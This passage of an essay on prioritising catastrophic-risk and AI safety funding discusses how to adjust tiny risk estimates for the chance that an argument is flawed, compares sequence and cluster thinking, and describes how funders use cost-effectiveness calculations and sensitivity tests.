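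P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is just over 1 in a million. That is about 1,000 times the report's figure of 1 in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

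A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In this field, one published price for a basis point was about 83 times too low because of an error in converting a percentage.

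Their main case study is the safety of particle colliders. An analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument contained one. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet that has survived. (Their corrected argument put the risk lower still, at less than 1 in a trillion per year.)

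The chance that a model is flawed matters most when the probability it gives is tiny, because almost any other value would be higher. If a model puts the risk from AI at 10%, a flaw could just as easily make that estimate too high as too low.

Independent evidence can limit the error if an estimate rests on a flawed argument. For example, asteroid surveys imply a risk from the largest asteroids about 100 times lower than the record of past impacts does. If there is a 1% chance that the surveys are badly wrong and the true risk is the historical average, the overall risk is still only about double the survey estimate. Ord and colleagues similarly praise a later report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for giving three separate arguments for safety, so that if one failed, another might still hold.

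Like the correction for noisy estimates, this adjustment moves an extreme result towards what a person would believe without the model, though it raises the number and the correction for noise usually lowers it. A higher risk doesn't necessarily make a proposed project more valuable. If the extra risk comes from something the model left out, a project designed around the model may do nothing to reduce it.

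### One long calculation or many arguments

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky described two ways to make decisions. In *sequence thinking*, a person puts every consideration into one calculation and accepts the result. In *cluster thinking*, they look at the decision from several perspectives and limit the influence of any perspective they aren't confident in, however large the benefit it implies.

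Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people settle in space. A sequence thinker halves the estimate for the vaccines twice, to allow for optimism and bad management. They cut the estimate for space research by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which divides it by 8,000. Space research still has the higher estimate if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times that of the vaccines. A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one weak point in favour of space research, and might still choose the vaccines because that charity is better organised, has expert support and resembles charities with good track records.

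He gave several reasons for expecting cluster thinking to produce better decisions. One missing or mistaken factor can badly distort a long calculation. Successful forecasters usually combine several models, and if one of them disagreed with the rest by a factor of ten billion, they would suspect a programming error. Expert opinion and ordinary moral rules can also be a good guide to effects that nobody has thought to include in the model.

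However, limiting the weight of uncertain arguments can mean ignoring real differences. Karnofsky at first resisted the idea that aid does far more good in poor countries than in rich ones, as well as some researchers' concerns about global catastrophes. He later decided that both had more careful research behind them than he had realised. Judging how much confidence each argument deserves also relies on the same intuition that Cotton-Barratt distrusts when comparing whole areas. Intuition is subject to the optimizer's curse too, since people can overrate their favourite option without doing any arithmetic.

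Karnofsky compromised by using explicit calculations to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice. He thought GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had probably been more useful for clarifying its views and revealing new questions than for ranking its top charities. This seems right for comparing very different areas. But when two projects address the same risk and most of the uncertain factors cancel, there is less reason to limit the calculation's weight.

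### What funders do

*How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes the approach to global health and wellbeing grants at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Staff estimate a grant's benefits and costs, often with optimistic and pessimistic versions, and check whether the result clears a minimum standard. The calculation doesn't settle the decision alone, because staff also consider the grantee's leadership and track record, and benefits that are hard to quantify.

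Even these estimates can change a lot. One grant helped fund a trial of a cheap cholesterol drug as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. More than a year later, staff thought they should have put the chance of success at 30% instead of 40%, and should have assumed that the grant would bring the treatment forward by three years instead of one. The second change alone triples the estimated benefit.

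Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* puts the current standard at roughly a year of healthy life for every $50 spent. The funder would accept either a near-certain return of 3,000 times its money or a 10% chance of 30,000 times. These are equally good if both estimates are equally reliable, but if the second has weaker evidence, it is more likely to be exaggerated. The funder also warns that models can overvalue whatever is easy to measure.

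Donors to AI safety have much less to go on. In Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, an online discussion, Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, gave several reasons why the field lacks a similar evaluator:

- Estimates go out of date quickly. A line of research can fall out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may become much less effective after an election. One study that GiveWell relies on took about eight years.
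- There are probably fewer small and medium-sized donors who would use the results.
- Comparing AI safety with GiveWell's charities requires views on difficult questions, such as how many people will live in the far future and how much their lives count.

The last problem is much smaller when a donor is choosing between two AI safety groups, because the value of averting a catastrophe cancels out of the comparison. The first problem remains, because the estimates would still need constant updating.

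Others in the discussion were more willing to attempt such estimates. Michael Dickens wanted people to put more work into them, though he thought that nobody could match GiveWell's rigour and that changing the inputs would radically change the results. Neel Nanda suggested estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve under each of several worldviews, so that donors could use the one closest to their own. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, already uses cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety. Public estimates are rare, partly because the field is small and close-knit, and criticising colleagues in public is uncomfortable. By April 2026, the funding platform Manifund had published one analysis, of YouTube channels about AI safety, and had no others planned.

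### Testing what could change the decision

Changing several inputs together can reveal risks that changing them one at a time misses. Open Philanthropy estimated that a project to validate a cheap scanner for lead in paint would return about 6,500 times its cost, well above the funder's standard of 2,000. The project still passed when staff replaced any single input with its pessimistic value. But if half as many countries adopted the scanner and the project deserved half as much of the credit, both within the staff's ranges, the return would be about 1,600, below the standard. If every input with a range took its pessimistic value, the return would be about 500. All of those inputs are unlikely to be so bad at once, but two of them could easily be.

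Comparing models that err in opposite directions is another useful test. Cotton-Barratt's two 2015 models gave different rankings, so the choice of whether to favour work on early AI depended on how much present work leads to future work. If both models had ranked work on early AI higher, that ranking would have been fairly safe even though neither model was realistic.

Separate methods also help with noisy estimates. In the example where an area's estimate of 1,000 was corrected to a median of 4, a second estimate of 1,000 with unrelated errors would raise the median to 10, and four such estimates in total would raise it to 32. Four models that all rely on the same guess about tractability would raise it much less, because their errors would be similar.

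When a ranking is close, research on the uncertain input may be worth more than acting immediately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending $100 million on area A would remove 10 basis points of risk. Spending it on area B has a 25% chance of removing 30 basis points and a 75% chance of removing 2, for an average of 9. Without more information, the funder should choose A. If the funder could first learn from research how well B would work, they would choose B a quarter of the time and A otherwise, removing 15 basis points on average. Even if the research cost $30 million, the remaining $70 million would remove an average of 10.5 basis points if the benefits are proportional to spending, slightly more than the 10 from funding A immediately.

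If B could remove at most 9.9 basis points of risk, research on B would be worthless for this decision, because the funder would choose A whatever the researchers found. Research on how many people will live in the future would also be worthless here, because it would change the estimated value of A and B by the same proportion.
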